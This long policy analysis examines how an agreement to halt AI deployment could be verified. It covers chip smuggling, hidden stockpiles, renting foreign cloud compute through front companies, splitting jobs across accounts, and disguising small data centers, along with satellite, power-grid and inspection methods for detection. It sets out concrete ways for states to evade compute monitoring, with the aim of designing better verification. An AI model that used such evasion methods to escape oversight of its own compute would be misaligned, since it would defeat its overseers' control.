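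Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, is harder to judge. Grunewald reports that between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. When *New York Times* reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees. Late that year, Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could account for only about 86,000 chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it didn't say how many were there.

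If Nvidia is right, the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's table of cases should be removed. But Grunewald also relays a newer allegation by two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive. They say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more than all of Epoch AI's cases combined. Nobody has said how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. One disputed audit and one anonymous allegation can therefore change the total by a couple of hundred thousand chips in either direction, which is a good reason not to rely on the median.

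In a third case, Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes indicate that Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, uses banned Nvidia servers inside China, renting them from a drone distributor that had acquired them from an offshoot of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. Lenders want to know what they're lending against, so a front company that borrows to buy chips may have to describe them in a document that outsiders can read.

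Large technology companies openly hold some of their data centers through joint ventures and special purpose vehicles (companies set up to own a single project), so an analyst who treated every unfamiliar owner as a front would raise many false alarms. A more useful sign is the typical case Grunewald describes, in which a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear business use for. An analyst can check for this with sales records and a rough idea of the local power supply.

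Smuggled chips are expensive but still affordable. Two of Epoch AI's cases imply a normal price of about $25,000 per H100 in a server. CNAS (2025) describes an order of 2,400 H100s for a customer in China at $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that markup, the small unit with 32 chips would cost an extra $800,000, and the 10,000-agent program an extra $38 million. The second figure might make a firm hesitate, but it would not deter a government willing to break an agreement for the program.

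Small purchases are also much harder to notice than OBON's. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were part of larger contracts with suppliers that lacked the usual credentials. Fifty-six chips would be more than enough for the 100-agent unit. C4ADS found the purchases because the buyers left government records, which a secret program might not do. The case closest to proven in Epoch AI's table is also modest. A plea deal tied the company Hao Global to 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, slightly more than the 10,000-agent program needs.

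Most of these traces exist because the buyers had to borrow, resell, advertise or invite bids, and each step created a record or a witness. A state that buys for its own use can skip most of those steps, so its chance of being caught is probably lower than the 25% that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling in general. Investigators who uncover a scheme usually find the chips already gone, so they know that the hidden stock exists but not where it is.

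### Why the date of the agreement matters

Chips made after an agreement are much easier to control than chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines for printing the finest circuits. Inspectors at those few factories could register each chip and follow it through packaging and testing to a declared site. If tracking failed, the parties could stop production altogether. A thief could still take a few chips in transit, but the system would remain useful even if a cheater needed fewer chips.

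Newer chips may also be able to report their location. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have studied location verification, which *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes as a way for regulators to determine where chips physically are. This would be most helpful for chips in use, since a chip stored without power presumably can't report its location.

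No inspector watched the chips that companies bought in 2023 or 2024. The maker may know its direct customer, but that customer was often a server assembler or a distributor, and the servers may have changed hands several times since. Chips in storage draw no power and need no cooling, so they also lack the physical signs of a data center. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so this stockpile was nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. The chips were there for commercial reasons, but they show that storage on this scale is feasible.

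The best time to build a hidden stock of chips is before the first declaration, when buying them is still legal and nobody is counting. Negotiations could easily last a year or more, which gives a government plenty of time to stockpile. The other side can reduce this advantage by requesting sales records from well before the talks began, comparing them with what the declared sites contain, and asking for an explanation of any large purchase with no matching machines.

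Once the agreement tracks every new chip, the hidden stock can only shrink, though how fast is unclear. If 10% of the chips failed each year (an invented rate), a stock of 10,000 would still have about 5,900 working after five years. The losses would seriously hinder a project trying to build more powerful AI, but the remaining chips would still be four times as many as the 10,000-agent program needs.

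### Chips made at home

All this assumes that an outsider can see the factories. That is less likely to hold for a state with its own chip industry, because its chips can go from factory to data center without crossing a border or appearing in a foreign company's accounts. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers but doesn't break them down by company.

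The first term in the subtraction is uncertain for these chips. Suppose Huawei made half of China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents. If outsiders underestimated its output by 10%, they would miss 56,000, more than enough for any deployment in the last section except a giant public service. Counting the chips by hand in every declared data center wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the missing chips would never have been on the list.

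America's rivals face a milder version of the same problem in counting American chips. Google has mostly kept its TPUs for itself, so there are few outside sales to count, and Epoch AI has to infer the numbers partly from the accounts of Broadcom, Google's supplier. This is one reason Epoch's range for TPUs is so wide. The problem is milder because Google depends on outside suppliers, and an agreement could require them to open their records.

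A secret chip factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants able to make leading AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly. They expect this to change if weaker chips become good enough to matter, but even then the factory would be easier to find than the data center it supplied. The more realistic danger is a known factory that underreports its output. To detect this, inspectors would need to count parts at several stages of production and track the rejects, because a chip written off as defective may still work.

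### Forecasts for an actual halt

The smuggling figures come from a world with export controls but no agreed inspections. Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty discussed earlier, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring if such a treaty were in force, though he says nobody knows. He has in mind chips hidden beforehand and gaming processors collected and modified for AI, though he thinks the second method would be easy to detect.

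In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at the top of Scher's range, when the world has about 200 million. That world total is in line with other forecasts, such as Dean's, which projects 100 million by December 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year. This would mean about 225 million by December 2028.

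| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents | Agents they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips with no traceable owner | About 1 million | 6.7 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.9 to 10.7 million |
| Scher | Unmonitored chips under a treaty | 10,000 to 500,000 | 67,000 to 3.3 million |
| AI Futures Project | A covert project in 2029 | About 500,000 | 3.3 million |

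(The last column uses the earlier figure of 1,500 H100s for 10,000 agents. A single site with even 10,000 H100s would be large enough for satellites to detect, so the larger stocks would be hard to run in one place.)

Neither Scher nor the scenario treats these numbers as very worrying. That may be right for their purposes, because both are concerned with someone secretly building a more powerful AI than anyone else has. The scenario argues that computing power is a key driver of progress, so a project with 0.25% of the world's chips would advance very slowly. It also argues, with less confidence, that a project of that size would very likely be discovered.

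A finished model runs equally well however much hardware other people have, so the share of the world's chips is the wrong measure for a deployment halt. Even 10,000 chips, Scher's low guess, would support more than six times the 10,000-agent program, which needs 1,500 H100-equivalents. As the world's stock grows, the same program needs a smaller share of it. If the stock were 200 million H100-equivalents, the program would need fewer than one in 100,000 of them.

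## Moving the work to data centers abroad

If inspectors visit only one country's data centers, a party without a hidden stock of chips can keep its model running by moving the work to another country. It can copy the weights to rented chips there, run them in a foreign data center it already owns, or ship its own machines abroad.

### Renting, owning and shipping

A connection of one gigabit per second can send the weights of a 500 GB model like Kimi in a little over an hour, but finding chips to run it may take longer. A customer with a running contract can start the same day, while a newcomer who wants 1,500 chips in a busy market might wait for months. Anyone who controls the rented machines may be able to copy the weights, so a government might hesitate to put its best model in a foreign-run data center.

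A foreign data center that the party already owns avoids both problems. Alibaba's cloud division opened one in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local companies, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. An owner can replace a customer's work with its own without signing anything. But company registers, land records and power contracts connect the site to its owner, so an inspector who looks abroad will probably start there.

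Shipping the hardware is slow and leaves the most records. The 10,000-agent program's 1,500 H100s fill about 188 machines worth some $60 million. Someone has to take the machines out of their racks, get them through customs in two countries, and find a site with 2 MW of spare power. The cheater could rent that site from a colocation company, which provides space, power and cooling for other people's servers. Even so, a cheater would probably ship chips only if it couldn't rent enough abroad or didn't trust a foreign owner with the weights. The 100-agent unit would be easier to move, since its four machines would fit in a van.

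| | Rented chips | Own site abroad | Shipped machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Hours with an existing contract, otherwise weeks or months | Hours | Weeks or months |
| Cost for 10,000 agents | About $26 million a year | The rent that other customers would have paid | Freight, space and power, plus the use of $60 million in chips |
| New paperwork | Contract, identity check, invoices | Almost none | Export and import papers, freight and insurance records, lease |

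(The times are rough guesses. The costs use the earlier figures of $2 per chip-hour and $40,000 per chip.)

### Chinese companies on foreign chips

The best evidence that relocation works comes from Chinese AI companies. US export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from them, but until November 2026 nothing in US law stopped them from using the same chips over the internet. Noah Tan collects the main cases in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training models for finance and science on about 2,300 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) in an Indonesian data center. A month later, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in other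 Southeast Asian data centers.

Either deal would provide more than enough chips for a hidden deployment. By LMSYS's measurements, about 310 GB200s could run the 10,000 agents. If the chips in the two deals performed equally well, INF Tech's could run over 70,000 agents and Tencent's nearly half a million. Tencent's price works out to $80,000 per chip over the whole contract, so 310 chips on the same terms would cost about $25 million.

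These companies were mostly training models, which is harder to do remotely than inference, so inference will work from another country too. The cases are much weaker evidence that relocation can stay secret. Reporters found the rentals, but as Noah Tan points out, the deals were legal and the companies weren't hiding them. A party faking a halt would try harder to hide its deals and would rent fewer chips.

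A company might not need a new contract to move its work abroad. Noah Tan reports that US cloud giants are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. A company that signed such a contract in 2025 to train models could use the same chips in 2029 to run a model it claims to have switched off. The data center's owner would see no change in the customer or the bill. An agreement should therefore require each party to list its existing foreign contracts as well as any it signs later.

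A last-minute rush would be easier to notice. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad ahead of new US restrictions they expected. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported this four days before the US announced its rule, citing three people familiar with the matter.

### Why nobody knows how much China rents

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The range is so wide because the low and high figures measure different things.

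The 9 million figure counts all the chips available to rent. King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the chips that cloud providers have set aside for the leading US AI labs leaves about 11 million. Sorting through Epoch AI's "Other" owners brings the total down to 9 million. This last step takes some judgment because Epoch AI has no full breakdown of that group, which includes dozens of small AI cloud companies that rent out their chips and government-backed projects that may not. China could be using all 9 million only if no other commercial customer in the world were using any.

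The 670,000 figure comes from rentals reported by journalists and other public sources. King thinks the true number is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate. The figure leaves out unreported deals, so it would miss any rental that a careful cheater kept secret. A simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk gave about 1 million, which King says would increase the computing available to China by at least 80%.

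ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a rough check on the total. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI work requires and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it appears.

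Cloud providers could settle the question, but King knows of none that shares such a figure with the public or the US government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. So the United States did not know, even to within a few hundred thousand, how many chips China, its main rival, was renting legally. The 10,000-agent program's 1,500 H100s would be about 0.2% of King's lower figure.

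### Front companies as tenants

Renting chips suits a front company better than buying them. The buyers in the smuggling cases gave themselves away partly by ordering more servers than they could store or power. A company that rents needs no warehouse or electricity supply of its own, so a firm with two employees can plausibly rent 1,500 chips. Noah Tan notes that anonymous shell companies can hide who owns a customer and that virtual private networks can hide where its users are.

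Ordinary business arrangements can have the same effect. Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. An inspector who asked YTL for a list of its tenants might have learned about Speedmatrix but not Alibaba. As with front-company buyers, these layers of companies prove little by themselves, but a tenant that spends $26 million a year on chips and has no visible customers is more suspicious.

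### Splitting one job over several accounts

A renter can also divide the work among several accounts or providers so that each part looks small. In the AAAI-26 paper *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit. They consider three ways to disguise a large training run: running it in consecutive stages, splitting it into parallel parts that exchange updates, or making it look like another kind of computing.

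Under the proposed check, a provider first compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The provider then adds together each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another. It also adds together flagged jobs that ran at the same time, but only if they exchanged a lot of data. If a combined total is too high, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

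Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch all three disguises. Neither splitting a run into stages nor adding fake activity reduces the total computing that the real work needs. The parallel version fails because the parts of a training run have to exchange huge amounts of data. They argue from scenarios and did not run the method on real or simulated cloud records, so there is no measured detection rate or false alarm rate. They also assume that providers know who their customers are and share records with each other or with a regulator, and that fewer than ten providers can handle leading training runs.

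The first step, flagging large computing jobs, would work fairly well on a large hidden deployment. The suggested threshold is around 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a single job, based on the reserved chips' theoretical maximum output. The 10,000-agent program, with 1,500 H100s, would reach that threshold in about eight days, while the 100-agent unit, with 32 chips, would take a year.

The second step would work badly. Seferis and Fist name one case that defeats it, training in parts that hardly communicate, which they think is still unproven for leading models. For inference this is routine, since copies of a model can run separately, so the check would treat ten parallel deployments as ten unrelated jobs. Adding up all of a customer's chip-hours, whether or not the jobs exchange data, would fix this only if the provider could tell that ten accounts belong to one customer. Even then, the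 customer could use a different provider for each deployment, since there are dozens of smaller cloud companies.

### Customer-identity checks

"Know your customer" rules for cloud computing would require providers to identify customers before renting them computing power, much as banks must identify customers before moving money for them. A basic version would have the provider record the customer's name, billing address, means of payment and the internet addresses they connect from. A stricter version would also require the provider to find out who ultimately owns and controls the customer, which matters when the customer is a front company.

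*On remote access compute*, an article in a newsletter on chip policy, notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed rules for verifying and reporting customers' identities, and argues that these would close the gap that let Chinese entities use restricted chips undetected. That seems too optimistic, since shell companies still open bank accounts despite decades of similar rules. Noah Tan adds that the US export control agency is already overstretched checking hardware, so most of the work would fall to cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

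The checks could still be very useful for counting. The ChinaTalk article that produced the 2.7 million figure argues that the US needs to see into cloud companies' operations even if it doesn't intend to block anyone. With verified records, an inspector could at least replace King's range with a number and then look for customers who don't fit.

### The law in the United States

For years, US export rules did not cover renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the rules, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet fell outside them, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

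The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has received its chips. Data centers that already served them have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Data centers must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

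"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or around 300 GB200s. The 10,000-agent program would need twice the limit with H100s but would be almost exactly at the limit with GB200s. The 100-agent unit would be far below it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centers together if a network links them to share work as a unified whole. That test makes sense for training, but separate copies of a model don't need such a link.

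The rule also depends on where the customer comes from, regardless of which model it runs, so it would barely affect an American firm that faked a halt by moving its model to Malaysia. The rule does require a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports might at least help an inspector decide where to look.

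Noah Tan explained in May 2026 that BIS has little power over data centers inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote access itself as an export. It had passed the House by then but not the Senate.

### The law in Malaysia

Malaysia is the most important test of what a host country will do, and its rules are not yet settled. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, the trade minister said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, which suggests that its current powers are limited. Six days later, he said that operators should comply with the new US rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

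According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the government was also asking Washington to explain the rule, looking into claims that companies had sent chips on to other countries, and preparing to notify all 117 approved data center projects of the requirements. For now, a Malaysian operator is subject to an American licensing rule that its own government tells it to follow, but neither the rule nor the government requires it to report that a customer is running a model that someone else has promised to switch off.

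### Who learns of the move

**The cloud provider** knows the most. Seferis and Fist list what providers can already record: the machines each customer reserves and for how long, the energy they use, the traffic in and out, and sometimes how busy each chip is. Providers don't collect the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore show an investigator that a customer had kept 1,500 chips busy around the clock since the week of the halt, but probably not which model was running. Noah Tan says providers are technically able to monitor customers' work but generally say they don't. US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, and Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries to those in the US.

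**The bank** can show where a front company's money comes from, and regular payments to a cloud provider are hard to explain if the company has no income. Banks also lend to the data centers themselves, so a data center owner that needs a loan may have to answer questions from its bank that it would refuse to answer for an inspector. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that lenders put about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers on hold as the US considered new controls.

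**The network operator** can show when two places began to communicate and roughly how much data passed between them. The amount won't attract attention. At about four bytes per token, the 10,000 agents' output comes to 1.2 MB per second, as much as two people streaming high-definition video. The weights are larger, but data centers routinely move files of that size. These records are mainly useful for confirming a suspicion, for example by linking a rented site in Johor to an office in the capital of the party that claims to have halted.

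**The host government** has customs declarations, company registrations, building permits and power agreements. These records are most useful for detecting shipped hardware and foreign-owned sites, and least useful for detecting a tenant who moves into a data center that is already running. The government's main advantage is that it can compel the other three to hand over their records.

Whether it does so will depend on who is asking. The US can threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips, both of which the rule lists. Malaysia has a lot to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts its data center and cloud investment at RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. The minister's advice to comply came two days after Washington announced the rule. If China suspected an American firm of running a halted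 model in Johor, it would have to apply its own pressure, perhaps through its control of rare earths and magnets.

A host country is more likely to refuse inspections if it is the cheater's ally, if it shares in the benefits, or if its own military uses the site. It may also have legitimate reasons to refuse. An inspector who searches a data center for one tenant's model could learn secrets about the others, and Noah Tan expects Southeast Asian governments to resent American authority over data centers in their countries. A country that hasn't signed anything has no duty to help, so parties to a halt should get the likely hosts to agree to inspections in advance, possibly in return for access to chips.

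### Germany's arms work abroad after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas, and Allied inspectors worked inside the country to enforce it. The German military moved some of the forbidden work abroad. In 1922 the aircraft maker Junkers agreed to run a factory near Moscow with German army money. The German army opened a flying school at Lipetsk, also in Soviet Russia, in 1925, and later a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing gas. A front company called GEFU handled much of the business. German shipyards set up a design office called IvS in The Hague in 1922, which designed submarines for foreign navies, including those of Turkey and Finland. This kept German designers in practice and let them try out boats that their own navy wanted.

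The Russian side of this stayed hidden from the public for about four years, although Allied intelligence services seem to have learned parts of it earlier. It came out because Junkers, which had lost heavily on its factory and wanted compensation from the defense ministry, gave members of parliament a memorandum about the arrangement. The *Manchester Guardian* published an account on December 3, 1926. Two weeks later the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described the dealings in parliament, and the government fell the next day. In 1927 a Berlin newspaper's investigation of a film company exposed the navy's secret funds, some of which had supported the office in The Hague.

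The inspectors made neither discovery, as their authority ended at the German border. Neither host had signed the treaty, and the Soviet Union was receiving training and technology in return. A hidden AI deployment would have fewer potential witnesses than a flying school, because the 10,000-agent program needs no airfield and very few staff. But it would still have suppliers and funders, and any of them could get into a dispute like the one with Junkers.

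The work continued after it was exposed. The tank school held its first courses in 1929, more than two years after Scheidemann's speech, and the Russian sites closed only in 1933, after Hitler came to power. In 1935 Germany launched its first new submarines, based on a boat that IvS had designed and tested in Finland. The Allies had withdrawn their inspectors in January 1927, a few weeks after the scandal broke. The chance of being found out had proved high, but the Allies did so little about it that Germany faced almost no consequences.

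## Hiding a data center at home

A party that hides its chips at home avoids dealing with foreign landlords, banks and customs officers, but it puts them in territory that inspectors may search. The site could be an ordinary industrial building, part of an existing data center or military base, a capsule on the seabed, or a tunnel. Whether outsiders can find it depends largely on its size.

### Detection by size

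Koopmanschap and Barten rate the main detection methods for sites of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They assume each chip draws roughly 1 kW, so the sites draw 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 MW.

| Method | Access needed | Owner hiding the site? | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | No | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Satellites | None | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly works |
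| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | No | Fails | Partly works | Works | Works |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly works |
| Electricity records | Power companies' cooperation | No | Fails | Partly works | Partly works | Works |
| Electricity records | Power companies' cooperation | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly works |
| Documents and human sources | Varies | No | Partly works | Partly works | Works | Works |

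Satellites can observe a suspected state without its permission, so Wasil and colleagues class them as "national technical means." The state can, however, close its airspace to aircraft and withhold electricity records. Other evidence can come from permits, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate from public information how small a deliberately hidden site intelligence agencies could find by combining every method.

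Satellites are much worse at spotting data centers with fewer than 10,000 chips because smaller sites can use more common cooling equipment. A 10 MW site usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. (In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do.) A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A 100 kW site needs only ordinary packaged air conditioners, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

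The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from one researcher's image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single public analysis can't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. Their ratings for deliberately hidden sites are even less certain, since nobody seems to have tested them.

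Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by considering how a state might cheat. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. Such a cluster draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect a state could disguise its cooling. They also estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site that stays below 10 MW could do ten times as much computing after five years.

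The 10,000-agent program, with its 1,500 H100s and 2 MW, is well within the range that a state could probably hide.

### What satellite images can show

Satellite images are better for following a known building project than for finding a secret one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Analysts can therefore use images to disprove an official statement about a site if they know where to look. But in May 2024, before the developer announced the location, an image of the site showed only storage units and two fenced construction yards.

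A finished data center changes little from month to month, and its chips are out of sight. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even some very large data centers may look too generic for an analyst to identify without already knowing their location. Imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest commercial price in the federation's report, $15 per square kilometer. A government with its own satellites would not have to pay that, but it would still have to choose which of millions of buildings to examine closely.

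Power equipment can be easier to see than the data center itself. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had revealed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. But that site can draw 300 MW, while a 2 MW deployment could run on a single generator the size of a shipping container.

Thermal images might help identify sites that look ordinary in daylight. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful details of buildings, but leaves testing this to future research.

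### How incomplete the public lists are

An inspector who compares satellite images with a public list of data centers will find many gaps in the list. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to catalog about 500 large AI systems, which it estimates made up only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. The dataset includes machines that match about half of the largest known training runs, but it includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

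Companies often keep their systems private or publicize only the biggest. Chinese owners also worry about attracting American sanctions, and China stopped submitting machines to the international ranking of supercomputers in 2022. Even so, Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover China about as well as they cover the United States.

Smaller sites are even harder to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of AI computing. The 10,000-agent program is fifty times smaller than a 100 MW site. A building's absence from a public list is therefore almost no evidence of whether its owner is hiding it.

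### What electricity records can show

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* looks for secret training sites in the United States, but most of its reasoning also applies to inference. A group of 16 H100s uses about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 households. The load is also unusually steady, which the paper measures as

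load factor = average load ÷ peak load.

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night. Agents that work around the clock would push it close to 1. In a sample of 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a model of the national building stock, about 8 in 492,000 did. If the sample's rate held across the country, there would be about 3,700 such buildings. Inspectors could visit even that many within a year or two.

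Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic because cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Both views can be right, since inspectors can't identify an AI site by its steady load but can use the load to narrow their list to a number of sites they could visit. Screening sites by load works less well for a hidden service whose users sleep at night, because its load would rise and fall like that of an ordinary business.

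Power companies already use such records to find much smaller loads. To help police find cannabis growers, Sacramento's utility gave them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, from some 4,000 sites of perhaps 20–40 kW each. The utility compared the power entering each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, traced the difference, and cut the theft by more than 80%. But a party hiding AI chips can pay for the electricity it uses, which leaves no difference to trace.

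The method also requires data that hasn't been falsified. A government checking one of its own companies can probably get that. If the government itself is cheating, it may control the company that keeps the records, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the grid.

A cheater can also generate its own power, which the electricity study leaves out. A diesel generator supplying 2 MW would burn roughly 12,000 liters a day, so a tanker would have to deliver fuel every two or three days. A gas pipeline would remove the need for tankers, but the fuel use would then show up in gas bills.

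### An ordinary industrial building

Teague and colleagues, who studied underwater data centers, judge that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underground or underwater. The machines can arrive in normal deliveries, nobody wonders why people go to work there, and the builders need no unusual equipment. The 1,500 H100s need about 300 square meters of floor space, plus room for cooling. The disguised site probably costs only a little more than an openly run data center, mostly for a cover business and cooling that doesn't attract attention.

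Electricity use and heat are most likely to reveal the site, because they continue for as long as the model runs. Repairs are less likely to reveal it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* assumes about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, so a technician would visit the 10,000-agent program about twice a week, which would look normal in a working factory.

To hide the steady load, a cheater could put the chips behind the electricity meter of a much larger user. The electricity study assumes this host must use at least five times as much power as the chips. It estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048, and about fifty could hide 20,000. Interpolating between these estimates gives roughly a thousand possible hosts for the 10,000-agent program.

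A thousand possible hosts is few enough to inspect. Inspectors making about 500 random visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding the site within two years, if they always recognized it when they visited. With GB200s, the program would draw only 650 kW, so there would be around 5,000 possible hosts, and inspectors would need about 2,400 visits a year for the same odds. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year.

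These figures are worse for inspectors than the study's own figures for training. A large training run split across 131 sites gives inspectors 131 chances to find one, so fewer than 3,000 visits a year are enough even among 235,000 possible hosts. An inference deployment may have only one site, in which case inspectors must check nearly every possible host. For the 100-agent unit, which has only 32 chips, they would need more than 20,000 visits.

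The host's managers would also have to know about the arrangement, or at least not look into what was using a sixth of their electricity. A state can order a factory it owns to cooperate, but a firm would need a willing partner, who could later report it.

### Inside a data center or military base

A cheater can avoid even paying for a cover business by hiding chips in a data center it has already declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes several ways to do this. The cheater could leave chips in a known server room but omit them from the count, put them in an area that supposedly contains none, or build a secret room for them. It could also move them during an inspection to a part of the building that the inspectors have already checked.

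The site already has power, cooling and technicians, so the owner's main extra cost is concealment. Operation and repairs would look normal from outside. The 10,000-agent program would add less than 1% to the electricity use of a 300 MW site. Satellite images couldn't reveal an increase that small, since Epoch AI says its estimates from cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two.

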